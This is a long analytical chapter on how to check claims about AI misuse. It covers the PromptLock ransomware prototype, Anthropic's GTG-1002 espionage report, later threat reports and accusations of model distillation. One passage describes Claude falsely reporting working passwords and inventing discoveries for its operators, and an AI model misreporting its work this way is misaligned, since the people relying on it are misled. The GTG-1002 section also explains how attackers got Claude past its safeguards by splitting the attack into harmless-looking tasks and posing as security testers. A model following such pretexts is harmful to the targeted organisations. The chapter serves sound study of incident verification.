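In AI misuse, the counterpart to dechallenge is for the AI company to ban an attacker's account while investigators watch whether the attacks stop. The result is harder to interpret than whether blisters heal after a patient stops taking a drug, because the attacker can decide how to respond to the ban.

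If the attacks stop after a ban, the attackers may have depended on the model, or they may have realised that somebody was watching and paused. If the attacks continue, AI may have made little difference, or the attackers may have switched to another model. The company that imposed the ban will struggle to tell which explanation is right, because it can no longer see the attackers' work.

Some attackers run downloaded models on their own computers, so they have no account to ban and no company can withdraw the model. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested a ransomware prototype only with models that anyone can download, partly because cloud providers suspend accounts over such requests.

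A ban is more informative if somebody outside the AI company keeps measuring the attacks. Suppose a gang sends 900 phishing emails a day in fluent Dutch, and after the ban it sends 850 a day, full of mistakes. AI seems to have improved the gang's Dutch but hardly affected how many emails it sent. However, the gang's only Dutch speaker might have left in the same week. If the gang opens a new account a month later and its Dutch recovers at once, that explanation becomes hard to believe, and an editor could raise the grade for difference from "possible" to "probable", but only for the language. Without measurements like these, a ban should not change the grade.

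### PromptLock

The prototype that Raz and colleagues tested was PromptLock. On the morning of 26 August 2025, ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov found it on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products. ESET announced the discovery later that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025).

Raz, a doctoral student at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded PromptLock during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). The team had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ESET knew only that the uploader was in the United States.

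ESET said in its original post that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. This statement predates ESET's correction, since it also appears in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), a copy of the post that the Cypriot telecoms company Primetel published on 28 August. Yet Slashdot wrote that an ESET researcher believed criminals were already using the program, and iTnews wrote that ESET had attributed it to malicious actors. The usual story, that a security firm mistook a student project for a criminal's weapon, is therefore unfair to ESET.

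ESET had a good clue in the ransom instructions, which included a bitcoin address associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unknown creator. A criminal who used that address would have sent the victim's money to someone else.

ESET was less careful in its publicity. In a press release of 27 August, it called the program "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate" and the threat "very real". But Cherepanov told ESET in an interview that the program as built did not pose a serious threat.

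The six claims come out as follows.

| Claim | ESET's position in August 2025 | Verdict after the university came forward |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | Samples on VirusTotal, no attack seen | Right. The software exists, but there was no attack |
| AI was used | The code contains instructions for a language model | Right. Its makers describe the same design |
| A named model was used | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the code refers to | Well supported |
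| AI made a difference | AI makes sophisticated attacks "dramatically easier" | Unproven. The makers tested the program in a laboratory, not against ordinary criminals |
| A named actor did it | Nobody named, but much talk of cybercriminals | Misleading. University researchers built it |
| The stated harm followed | None, but a "very real" threat | No harm. The program does not work outside a laboratory |

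A second firm's analysis supports the third verdict. About a year after the discovery, Dongaonkar analysed a sample for the security company SonicWall and identified the same model (*AI Meets Ransomware*). ESET had made such checks easier by publishing the fingerprints of seven files as indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack that others can look for in their own systems.

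The university is an interested party too, since a prototype that alarmed the security industry is good publicity. Raz told CyberScoop that the program got widespread coverage because it was presented as something found "in the wild". According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, security analysts "mistook it for real malware", but this account omits ESET's early suspicion.

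Its claim to have built PromptLock is nevertheless convincing, because ESET accepted it despite having a commercial reason to resist it. ESET first wrote that the prototype "closely resembles" its samples, and a few months later that the two matched. Their agreement that PromptLock was the first of its kind is much weaker evidence, because both sides benefit from that claim. It also depends on whether a program that nobody has used to extort money counts as ransomware.

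### How the correction travelled

ESET added a note about the university, dated 3 September, to the top of its post. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the firm had learned where the ransomware came from two days after its announcement. If both dates are right, ESET then took almost a week to publish the correction. ESET also wrote in the note that its findings "remain valid", which is true of its technical analysis but not of its statements about cybercriminals.

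Some outlets handled the news well. Infosecurity Magazine added an update under its own heading to its original story, so anyone who opened an old link would see it. But ESET's press release of 27 August still had no correction in July 2026. On 16 December 2025, in a release promoting its threat report, ESET also announced that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality". The release used PromptLock as the example and didn't mention the university, although the report itself credits the academics.

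OODA Loop's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat* then enlarged the error further. It summarised the threat report as showing that AI-powered malware was "now targeting systems globally", and named PromptLock first. Dongaonkar's analysis does not mention the university either, and describes the program as sending files to "the attacker's infrastructure".

The AIM's entry, the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), correctly classes PromptLock as a hazard. But the software had labelled two of the five articles shown there as incidents, and both articles appeared after ESET's correction. An analyst who counted articles instead of entries would have wrongly concluded that PromptLock had caused harm.

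### Correcting a record

When later evidence removes a claim, the right correction depends on which claim has gone.

| Claim that fails | What to do with the record |
|---|---|
| An event occurred | Withdraw it and leave a notice in its place |
| AI was used | Take it out of the AI incidents, even if the crime was real |
| A named model was used | Remove the model and its developer, and keep the incident |
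| AI made a difference | Decide again whether AI helped cause the harm |
| A named actor did it | Remove the name at once, and keep the incident |
| The stated harm followed | Correct the figure, or reclassify the record as an issue if there was neither harm nor near harm |

In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If new reporting undermines a central claim, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged, the editor should pause work on the record or revise it to show the doubt. If there is no longer any evidence that AI was involved, the editor may have to remove the record from the incident collection. They also warn against changing what an incident covers without saying so.

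Deleting the page would usually be a mistake. Someone who reads Dongaonkar's post and searches a database for PromptLock should find the correction, because if they find nothing, they may submit it as a new incident. The international format for electronic drug reports has a similar safeguard. A company can nullify a case it has already sent but must state why.

An editor who had filed PromptLock as an incident in August 2025 could have put this notice at the top of the entry:

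> **This entry was moved from incidents to issues on 4 September 2025.** It had described PromptLock as criminal ransomware. Researchers at New York University say they built it as a prototype, and ESET accepts this. Its use of AI is established, and no harm is known. The earlier text is below.

The editor should then correct any published totals that included the entry and tell anyone known to have cited it. Keeping the earlier text lets readers see what changed, but an accusation against a wrongly named person or company should not remain public. The notice can state that the entry named the wrong party without repeating the name.

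A correction needs evidence as good as the evidence for the claim it replaces. If a company denies that criminals used its model, the editor should add the denial to the record but change the verdict only if the company produces evidence that others can check.

Later events do not make a failed record valid. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AIM entry from July, describes an extortion campaign in which an AI system broke into a database and encrypted or deleted its records without human help. The campaign is close to what ESET had warned about, but PromptLock is still a prototype that harmed nobody. The campaign needs its own record, built from the articles behind the entry's machine-written summary.

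## Claims that only the AI company can check

SonicWall's analyst could test ESET's account of PromptLock because copies of the program were in circulation. When criminals misuse an AI company's own model, the best evidence is usually the log of their requests and the model's responses, which only the company has. A claim that depends on such evidence is a sole-source claim, meaning that only the party making it can check it.

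Companies have legitimate reasons to keep logs private. The log of an attack can contain stolen passwords, victims' personal data and working attack code, and it shows which prompts got past the model's safeguards. Companies therefore can't reasonably publish full logs, so an editor has to look for other evidence that could support the claim.

### What a log can show

A log from an ordinary chatbot shows little beyond what somebody asked for, but an AI agent also runs commands and reads the results, so its log records those too. If an agent scans a hospital's network, its log includes the replies from the hospital's servers, and the AI company may then know more about the break-in than the hospital does.

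Users can lie to a model. A hacker can pretend to be a hospital's own security tester, and a real tester's log would look much the same. The model may also be attacking a practice copy of the hospital's network that the hacker built at home.

The company also cannot see what attackers do with other tools. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe an influence operation once the operation goes live. The report also describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished platform ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

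### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contains one of the most widely discussed sole-source claims. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and described as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

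According to Anthropic, human operators chose each target. They had built a framework that divided an attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless by itself. They told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A human reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.

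Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. Humans approved the use of sensitive passwords and the final choice of data to steal. Claude kept written records throughout, so that another operator could take over. Anthropic saw evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams.

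Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and informed the authorities. It published its report on 13 November.

Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of break-ins by the group. If that means four, the success rate was about 13%. Nobody can tell whether this is high or low for an AI-run campaign, because there is no figure for the same group attacking the same organisations without AI.

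Claude frequently overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic describes this as an obstacle for attackers, but it is a problem for investigators too, because a log entry in which Claude reports obtaining an administrator's password does not show that it did. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this investigation and did not explain how its staff checked the results.

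The six claims are unevenly supported.

| Claim | What Anthropic published | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | About 30 targets and a "handful" of confirmed break-ins, without names | The organisations it notified |
| AI was used | A step-by-step description, without excerpts from the logs | Nobody directly, though victims could look for inhumanly fast activity |
| A named model was used | Claude, through accounts that Anthropic banned | Nobody without the logs |
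| AI made a difference | The share of work that Claude performed | Investigators who know the group's earlier operations |
| A named actor did it | A Chinese state-sponsored group, without reasons | Intelligence agencies and other security firms |
| The stated harm followed | Theft of passwords, system settings and sensitive data, without amounts | The same organisations |

### What "80 to 90%" measures

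The most quoted figure in the report is its estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. Anthropic based this on the tempo of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It did not publish the calculation or define a unit of work.

The share of work credited to AI depends on what counts as a task. Suppose an agent scans 999 servers and a human then decides which one to attack. AI did 99.9% of the work if each scan and each decision counts as one task, but none of it if only decisions count. Ordinary scanning programs also check thousands of servers without help, so a high share of automated steps is not in itself new.

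Two worked examples in the report allow a rough check of Anthropic's estimate, using time spent. In the first, Claude spends 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human spends 2 to 10 minutes. In the second, Claude spends 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the human spends 5 to 20 minutes. These ranges put the human share of the time between 1% and 14%, which is broadly compatible with Anthropic's estimate. However, the examples come from the same source as the estimate, and it is unclear whether the weeks or months of building the framework count as human effort.

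At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. No human types that fast, so this is good evidence that software was driving the attack. The 80 to 90% figure for Claude's share of the work does not mean that 80 to 90% of the attacks succeeded, that AI made the attacks 80 to 90% more effective, or that the group would have achieved only a fifth as much without it. The figure also includes Claude's failed and imaginary discoveries, unless Anthropic removed them before counting.

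Anthropic's September 2026 report usefully describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and notes that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

### The critics and the case for Anthropic

Security specialists objected within days, and the technology news site The Stack collected their comments. A consultant who goes by Kostas T complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise and no hint of how it had identified the group, and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, djnn, had expected domain names, file fingerprints and the addresses behind phishing emails, and wrote that very little in the report was verifiable.

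Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to have open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun was not neutral, since Meta had released open models, and his remark concerns Anthropic's motive rather than the facts of the campaign. But the report does have promotional value, because it ends by arguing that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude "crucial for cyber defense" and advises security teams to experiment with AI.

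In Anthropic's defence, nobody else could have reported the campaign in this form. The attackers mostly used common open-source tools, so a victim might have noticed how fast the tools were running but would not have seen that a model was choosing the commands. If Anthropic had waited for outside proof, the public might never have heard of the case.

The attackers' reliance on common tools also partly explains the missing technical detail, since the fingerprint of a popular scanner would mostly flag legitimate testers. It does not explain why Anthropic did not publish the addresses of the attackers' own servers. The attackers tested weaknesses by making the target's machine contact these servers. Anthropic's logs very probably contained the addresses, and any organisation could have searched its records for them. Anthropic may have shared them privately with the authorities and industry partners,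 which would have helped to protect those partners but still left the public with nothing to check.

The criticism about attribution is harder to answer. Investigators often withhold details that would reveal how they caught a spy, but they can usually describe the kind of evidence they have, such as the attackers' working hours, language or reused servers. Anthropic gave no reasons for its attribution in its full report, although it expressed "high confidence" in it elsewhere, according to The Stack. Its September 2026 report calls the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may be looser wording, but an editor should record both versions with their dates. The later report also mentions a "GTG-10002" from earlier reporting, which is probably the same group's label with an extra digit.

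Anthropic also went beyond its evidence when it wrote that the case probably reflects how attackers use all leading AI models. It acknowledged in the same sentence that it can see only how Claude is used.

In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, published a blog post on Claude's ability to find complex security flaws in source code. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in the post's example, the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that the post was for a broad, non-expert audience. Heelan could catch the mistake because the post included the example, but outsiders could not see a similar mistake in the GTG-1002 logs.

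On the scale proposed in the previous section, the claim that this campaign used AI is "probable", because Anthropic has a direct record of it but no one else has examined that record. The claim that AI made a difference is "possible", because a well-resourced state group could presumably have run the same tools with more staff.

### How other companies disclose

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published five weeks earlier. Volexity was highly confident that a group it calls UTA0388, which The Stack says is believed to be linked to China, was using language models. The firm could not see any prompts, so it inferred this from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive, and it published indicators of compromise.

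| Report | What outsiders can check | Basis for the claim that AI was used |
|---|---|---|
| Volexity on UTA0388, October 2025 | Indicators and attack techniques | Inference from the attackers' behaviour |
| OpenAI's threat report, October 2025 | Techniques, matched to a standard industry catalogue | Activity on its own service |
| Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | A general description of the method | Activity on its own service |
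| Microsoft on the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, July 2026 | Malicious programs and redirected traffic | Mainly the style of one program's code |

Volexity and Microsoft had good evidence of the attacks and weaker evidence of AI use, while Anthropic had the reverse. Combining both kinds of evidence about the same event would give any of these cases the strongest support. OpenAI offers a useful example of restraint, since it described some of the malware that attackers had built with its models as basic prototypes of low to middling maturity, which is unlikely to promote those models.

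### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's next major threat report covers about 40 cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from espionage and fake news to weapons software. It gives outsiders more to check than the GTG-1002 report did, but how much they can check depends on the type of case.

Many of the hacking, fraud and propaganda cases include technical indicators. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published domain names, a server address and the technical names of two apps. Anyone can use these to confirm that the apps existed, but not the more interesting claim that Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters, who talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

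Some lists of "indicators" do little to help outsiders check a claim. The list for a Chinese operation that monitored religious groups consists of state priorities, types of target, features of document templates and typical vocabulary. A church that suspected surveillance couldn't search its computers for any of these. In its five biological cases, Anthropic named some of the viruses but withheld the institutions and countries involved, because it did not claim that the scientists meant harm and did not want to expose them to harm. That is a decent reason, but it means readers must rely almost entirely on Anthropic's word for those cases.

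Several cases match outside findings, as the hotel Wi-Fi campaign does. The matches vary in strength.

| Case | Outside finding | What the match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform linked to the vendor S2T | A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar product in a leaked brochure | The vendor offers such products. The brochure is no evidence of what this account did in 2026 |
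| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner began Anthropic's inquiry | The people and the station are real. The two inquiries are not fully independent |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | OpenAI passed on a tip about activity on its own platform | Two companies saw signs of the operation in separate records |
| Articles for Russian state media | A post by Sputnik Africa matched Claude's output exactly | The text reached the public. Only Anthropic can show that Claude produced it first |

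Anthropic also states its confidence more carefully than it did in 2025. It has medium confidence that a contractor ran one Chinese monitoring operation and high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor. It has low confidence that the actor trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor. It says it could not verify view counts from a Malaysian propaganda operation because they came from the operators' own software. The GTG-1002 report describes a "handful" of successes, while the newer report says that a French-speaking hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

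Anthropic's treatment of uplift is weaker. It judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, but has no measurements of the same actors working without AI. Instead, it relies on statements such as the claim that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators until recently. That is plausible for a single hacktivist who built a search engine for stolen personal data, but less informative about a Russian espionage group that already had skilled operators.

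Anthropic makes a more modest claim about one of the biological cases, a project on bird flu. It estimates that two older Claude models gave the researcher mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This estimate also suits the company, which credits its safeguards with keeping the researcher away from stronger models. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, suits it too, and a reader can't tell whether there was none or whether Anthropic missed it.

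### What "aren't typical misuse" means

Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse." If its account is accurate, each type of misuse in the report happened at least once. Readers cannot tell from the cases how common any type is, whether it is increasing, or what most misuse looks like, because the selection would leave out ordinary misuse, such as a fraudster asking a chatbot to correct a phishing email.

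Anthropic sometimes exceeds this limit. It reports that AI carried out or coordinated the attack in a majority of its hacking cases, and it presents growing autonomy as a trend. But autonomous attacks are more novel than a criminal asking for advice, so cases selected for novelty will tend to be mostly autonomous attacks, whatever the rest of the activity looks like.

One figure in the report is more useful because it comes from a search with a defined period and population, which another investigator with access could repeat. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An outsider still can't judge how complete the search was.

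### Accusations that Chinese rivals copied Claude

In the last part of the September report, Anthropic is the accuser, the alleged victim and a competitor of the accused. It alleges that seven Chinese companies secretly copied Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a standard technique when a developer uses its own model or has permission. Anthropic objects to companies doing it covertly, through fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys.

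Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors would want to know whether cheap Chinese models threatened its business. The accusation suggests that rivals depend on Claude, but also that Anthropic struggles to stop them from using it.

Anthropic had made similar accusations twice that year. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the security-law website Lawfare. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figure for Alibaba is 151 million exchanges between May and July. Since the periods overlap, either the traffic grew sharply or Anthropic later linked many more accounts to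 the company.

Each accusation combines three claims. Anthropic can see directly that a group of accounts sent millions of suspicious requests. It has to infer which company was behind them, which is difficult because the same resellers serve several customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it associated with Alibaba. The third claim is that a company trained its models on the answers, which would happen on that company's own computers.

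Anthropic may have better evidence for the third claim than one would expect. It reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training, so Anthropic's logs may contain some of SenseTime's plans. Anthropic also states as fact that Alibaba used Claude's answers for three versions of its Qwen model, but writes that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, "likely" used them in training.

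Outsiders could check one accusation more easily than most. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. Customers who saved their answers could compare them with the usual output of Claude and Kimi, and the services that route requests between models may have kept records.

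### The replies

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson answered on behalf of the industry, calling the American allegations groundless and describing distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). This description of distillation is true, but it does not address the fake accounts.

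Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment on the June accusation. Silence is weak evidence because a company's lawyers may advise it whether or not the accusation is true. Tian Feng, the expert who dismissed the claims in that article, used to be a dean at a SenseTime research institute, and Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

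### Does the US government's advisory confirm the accusations?

In the same week as Anthropic's report, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), agrees with Anthropic's report on five companies, and an editor might take it as independent confirmation.

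| Company | Anthropic's allegation | The agencies' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Distillation in late 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Distillation since at least mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July 2026 | Distillation from late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days of June and July 2026 | Billions of units of text by mid-2026 |
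| MiniMax | A reseller run through a shell company | Distillation in late 2025 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 exchanges in 20 days of March and April 2026 | None |
| SenseTime | Purchase of logged conversations | None |
| StepFun | None | Distillation in late 2025 and early 2026 |

The sources agree less closely than they appear to, because their allegations often concern different periods. The agencies' statement that Alibaba copied Claude in late 2025 cannot confirm that Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Claude the following summer.

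The advisory contains material from outside Anthropic's report. It covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, accuses StepFun, and alleges that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot focuses on Claude Opus models. The agencies also think the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, which would be hard to learn from an AI company's logs. They could have relied on their own intelligence, private information from the American companies, or both. They give models and dates for the DeepSeek and Moonshot campaigns but cite no source for those details.

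Its dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, too late to have been used to train R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but mistakes like this suggest that whoever assembled the list didn't check it closely.

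The companies made their claims before the government did, which is another reason for caution. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in February 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo that made the accusation in April, and the advisory followed in September. If the government's statements rest on what the companies told officials, they lend the claims authority without adding evidence.

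The February reports are better corroboration in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own logs and both blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They are also rivals, although they share an interest in rules against copying. The claim of large-scale copying by Chinese companies is therefore well supported, but Anthropic is still the only source for its individual totals.

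Other accounts soon dropped these distinctions. The agencies had described "malicious" distillation that violated terms of use, but CyberScoop described an effort to copy the models "illegally", which is a different charge. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AIM entry, begins with an accusation but refers to "this industrial-scale theft" as a fact by its second sentence. An analyst told the security association ASIS International that such beliefs influence American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". An editor should keep the word "alleged" in the entry and list the advisory as a source whose independence is unknown.

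### Checking a claim without publishing the logs

There are at least three ways to confirm parts of a sole-source claim while keeping the logs private. A company can also state its confidence in each claim, although this doesn't confirm the claim.

| Method | What it can confirm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by victims | The event and the harm | Bad publicity and possible lawsuits for the victims |
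| Sharing with rival investigators | The actor, the servers and sometimes the use of AI | Exposure of customers' data and detection methods |
| Inspection by an auditor or government institute | The use of AI, the model and the company's figures | Money, months of work and access to private conversations |
| A confidence level for each claim | Nothing by itself | Little, apart from a less impressive report |

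Victims can confirm an attack without identifying themselves to the public. Anthropic notified affected organisations in the GTG-1002 case, so it could have asked them to confirm the break-ins to a national cyber agency. If the agency had then stated that, say, four organisations had found matching intrusions, that would have settled whether the event occurred. It would not have shown that Claude was involved, and an organisation that never found the intruder could not have confirmed a break-in.

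AI companies already share information with each other, as OpenAI's tip about Kenya shows. This is especially useful when one operation uses models from several companies. The studio behind the fake dating apps ran its invented characters on Claude but used other companies' models for short replies and profile pictures, so those companies hold the rest of the evidence.

If Anthropic sends a rival its complete findings, the rival may just agree with them. A better test is to first send only a few server addresses and dates and ask what the rival sees. If the rival independently describes the same operation, the match is strong evidence. Testing this way takes longer, and the attackers may continue in the meantime. Rivals may also be too willing to confirm a threat that makes the whole industry's products look powerful.

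An inspector could check claims that no victim or rival can see. For GTG-1002, the inspector might proceed as follows.

1. Anthropic seals the relevant logs when it publishes its report and releases a digital fingerprint of the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint.
2. The inspector reads the file on Anthropic's premises and draws a random sample of tasks.
3. For each task, the inspector records who began it, who carried it out and whether it succeeded, using definitions fixed in advance.
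4. The inspector recalculates the 80 to 90% figure and compares Claude's reported successes with the replies from the victims' systems.
5. The inspector publishes a verdict on each claim, without names or attack code.

The fingerprint takes almost no effort to make, but it proves only that nobody has altered the file since then. Anthropic could still have left out accounts that did not support its claims, so the inspector would also need to examine how it selected them.

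Inspection has other drawbacks. The inspector must read the private conversations of people who may be innocent, and few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance to judge an attribution to a foreign state. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A government institute does not depend on the company's fees, but its government may have an interest in the result. If an American institute judges accusations against Chinese companies, for example, an institute from another country should also take part. This assumes that the company agrees to the inspection, since inspection by legal order raises different questions.

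Confidence levels take so little effort to add that no company has a good excuse for leaving them out. They are most useful with a short reason for each claim. A company reporting an attack on a hospital might state high confidence that AI wrote the malicious program, because the program in its log matches the one on the hospital's server. It might have only low confidence that a foreign state was responsible, because the only evidence is the attackers' language and working hours.

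A stated confidence level is still the company's opinion of its own work. It becomes more informative over time if the company keeps a public list of its past claims and an outsider checks how they turned out. If courts, victims or other investigators eventually confirm nine in ten of the claims a company made with high confidence, readers will know roughly how much to trust its other high-confidence claims. The company would have to accept that the list will also show its mistakes.

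## Weighting a source that has something to gain

Until inspections and scored track records become common, an editor will often have to weigh a claim that only an interested party can check. Suppose the editor thinks a claim is 30% likely before seeing any report of it. How likely should the editor think it is after reading a report by someone who gains if people believe it?

A report is less informative when the reporter has something to gain from the claim, though the claim may still be true. In the case of the father's phone call, a police laboratory with nothing to sell would have little reason to call a human voice synthetic. The vendor of detection software might do so by mistake, because people check a welcome result less carefully than an unwelcome one. The vendor's statement is therefore weaker evidence that the voice was cloned, even if everyone at the company is honest.

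### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio expresses this difference as a number. It is the probability that the reporter would publish the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the reporter would publish it if it were false. The reader converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. A probability of 30%, for example, means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43.

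The figures in this example are illustrative. An AI company announces that a gang used its model to break into a bank. If the break-in happened, the company would publish the story with probability 0.9. If it didn't happen, for instance because the gang was only attacking a practice copy of the bank's network, the company would misread its logs and publish anyway with probability 0.45. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.45, or 2.

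| Evidence, in order of arrival | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| The AI company's report | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| A newspaper story that copies the report | 1 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Confirmation by the bank from its own records | 10 | 8.6 | 90% |

The newspaper would have copied the report whether or not the break-in happened, so its story has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. An editor who mistook the story for a second independent report, with a ratio of 2, would reach 63% before hearing from the bank. Three such copies, counted this way, would take the editor to 87%, almost as far as the bank's confirmation does.

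Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so it is better to try a range. If the company's chance of publishing a false story is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.75, a reader who sees its report should be between 34% and 56% confident that the story is true. Once the bank confirms the break-in, that confidence rises to between 84% and 93%. The editor's opinion of the company matters a good deal at first and much less after the confirmation, so an hour trying to reach the bank is usually more useful than an hour debating the company's motives.

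Each claim a company makes needs its own ratio. In Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, for example, the claim that somebody used Claude deserves a higher ratio than the claim that the Chinese state was behind it.

A company's silence can also be evidence. If the same company would have noticed the break-in but says nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.55, and the probability falls from 30% to about 7%. This inference works only for incidents that a company would be keen to report.

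### What commercial threat reports leave out

A likelihood ratio helps a reader weigh a report, but it can't correct for the cases an interested party never writes up. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay studied such omissions in *A tale of two cybers*, for which they collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018 on targeted hacking. Security firms had published 629 of them, and independent research centres the other 71.

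They argue that a firm's free public reports advertise its paid intelligence reports and protection services, so the firm does best to write about unusual techniques, rich or famous victims and notorious attackers. A researcher at one prominent firm told them that a case needs "something unique" to get into a public report. Charities, journalists and dissidents, whom the study groups as civil society, have little money for protection, and attackers can often reach them with ordinary phishing.

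Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Such a threat was the main subject of 22 reports, a secondary subject of 30, and a passing mention in the other 30. Coverage fell even further short for commercial spyware, which governments buy to read people's phones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found servers for this spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018. Just eight commercial reports followed its use against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society.

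These figures also have an innocent explanation. A security firm mostly sees its customers' networks, and few charities are customers, so it may have left out attacks that it never saw. Reports on APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence, suggest that this isn't the only reason. SecureWorks, a commercial firm, found that civil society made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's 2016 phishing campaigns, second only to the military at 41%. FireEye's first report on APT28, in 2014, had mentioned the group's interest in journalists. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. Some of the others had no reason to mention it, since a report on an attack against an embassy need not discuss journalists, but the firms collectively had the information and seldom used it.

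Nobody knows what share of all hacking is aimed at civil society, so the study can't establish how far 13% falls below the true share. Its authors also have a stake in the answer, because Deibert directs Citizen Lab. They acknowledge that the independent centres have their own selection bias, towards civil society cases.

The data predate today's chatbots, but security firms' incentives have not changed, so their reports on AI misuse probably cover too little of what happens to people who don't buy their services, such as a woman whose former partner uses a cloned voice to harass her. Even if all 629 reports in the data were accurate, a policymaker who read them all would have got a distorted idea of who needs protection.

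### Repeating an analysis without one class of reporter

An editor can test how much a finding depends on one kind of reporter by recalculating it without their reports. Researchers did this and found that lawyers' reports had inflated the signal for the HIV drug tenofovir. The figures in Maschmeyer and colleagues allow the same test of the claim that China, Russia and Iran are behind most state cyberattacks on civil society.

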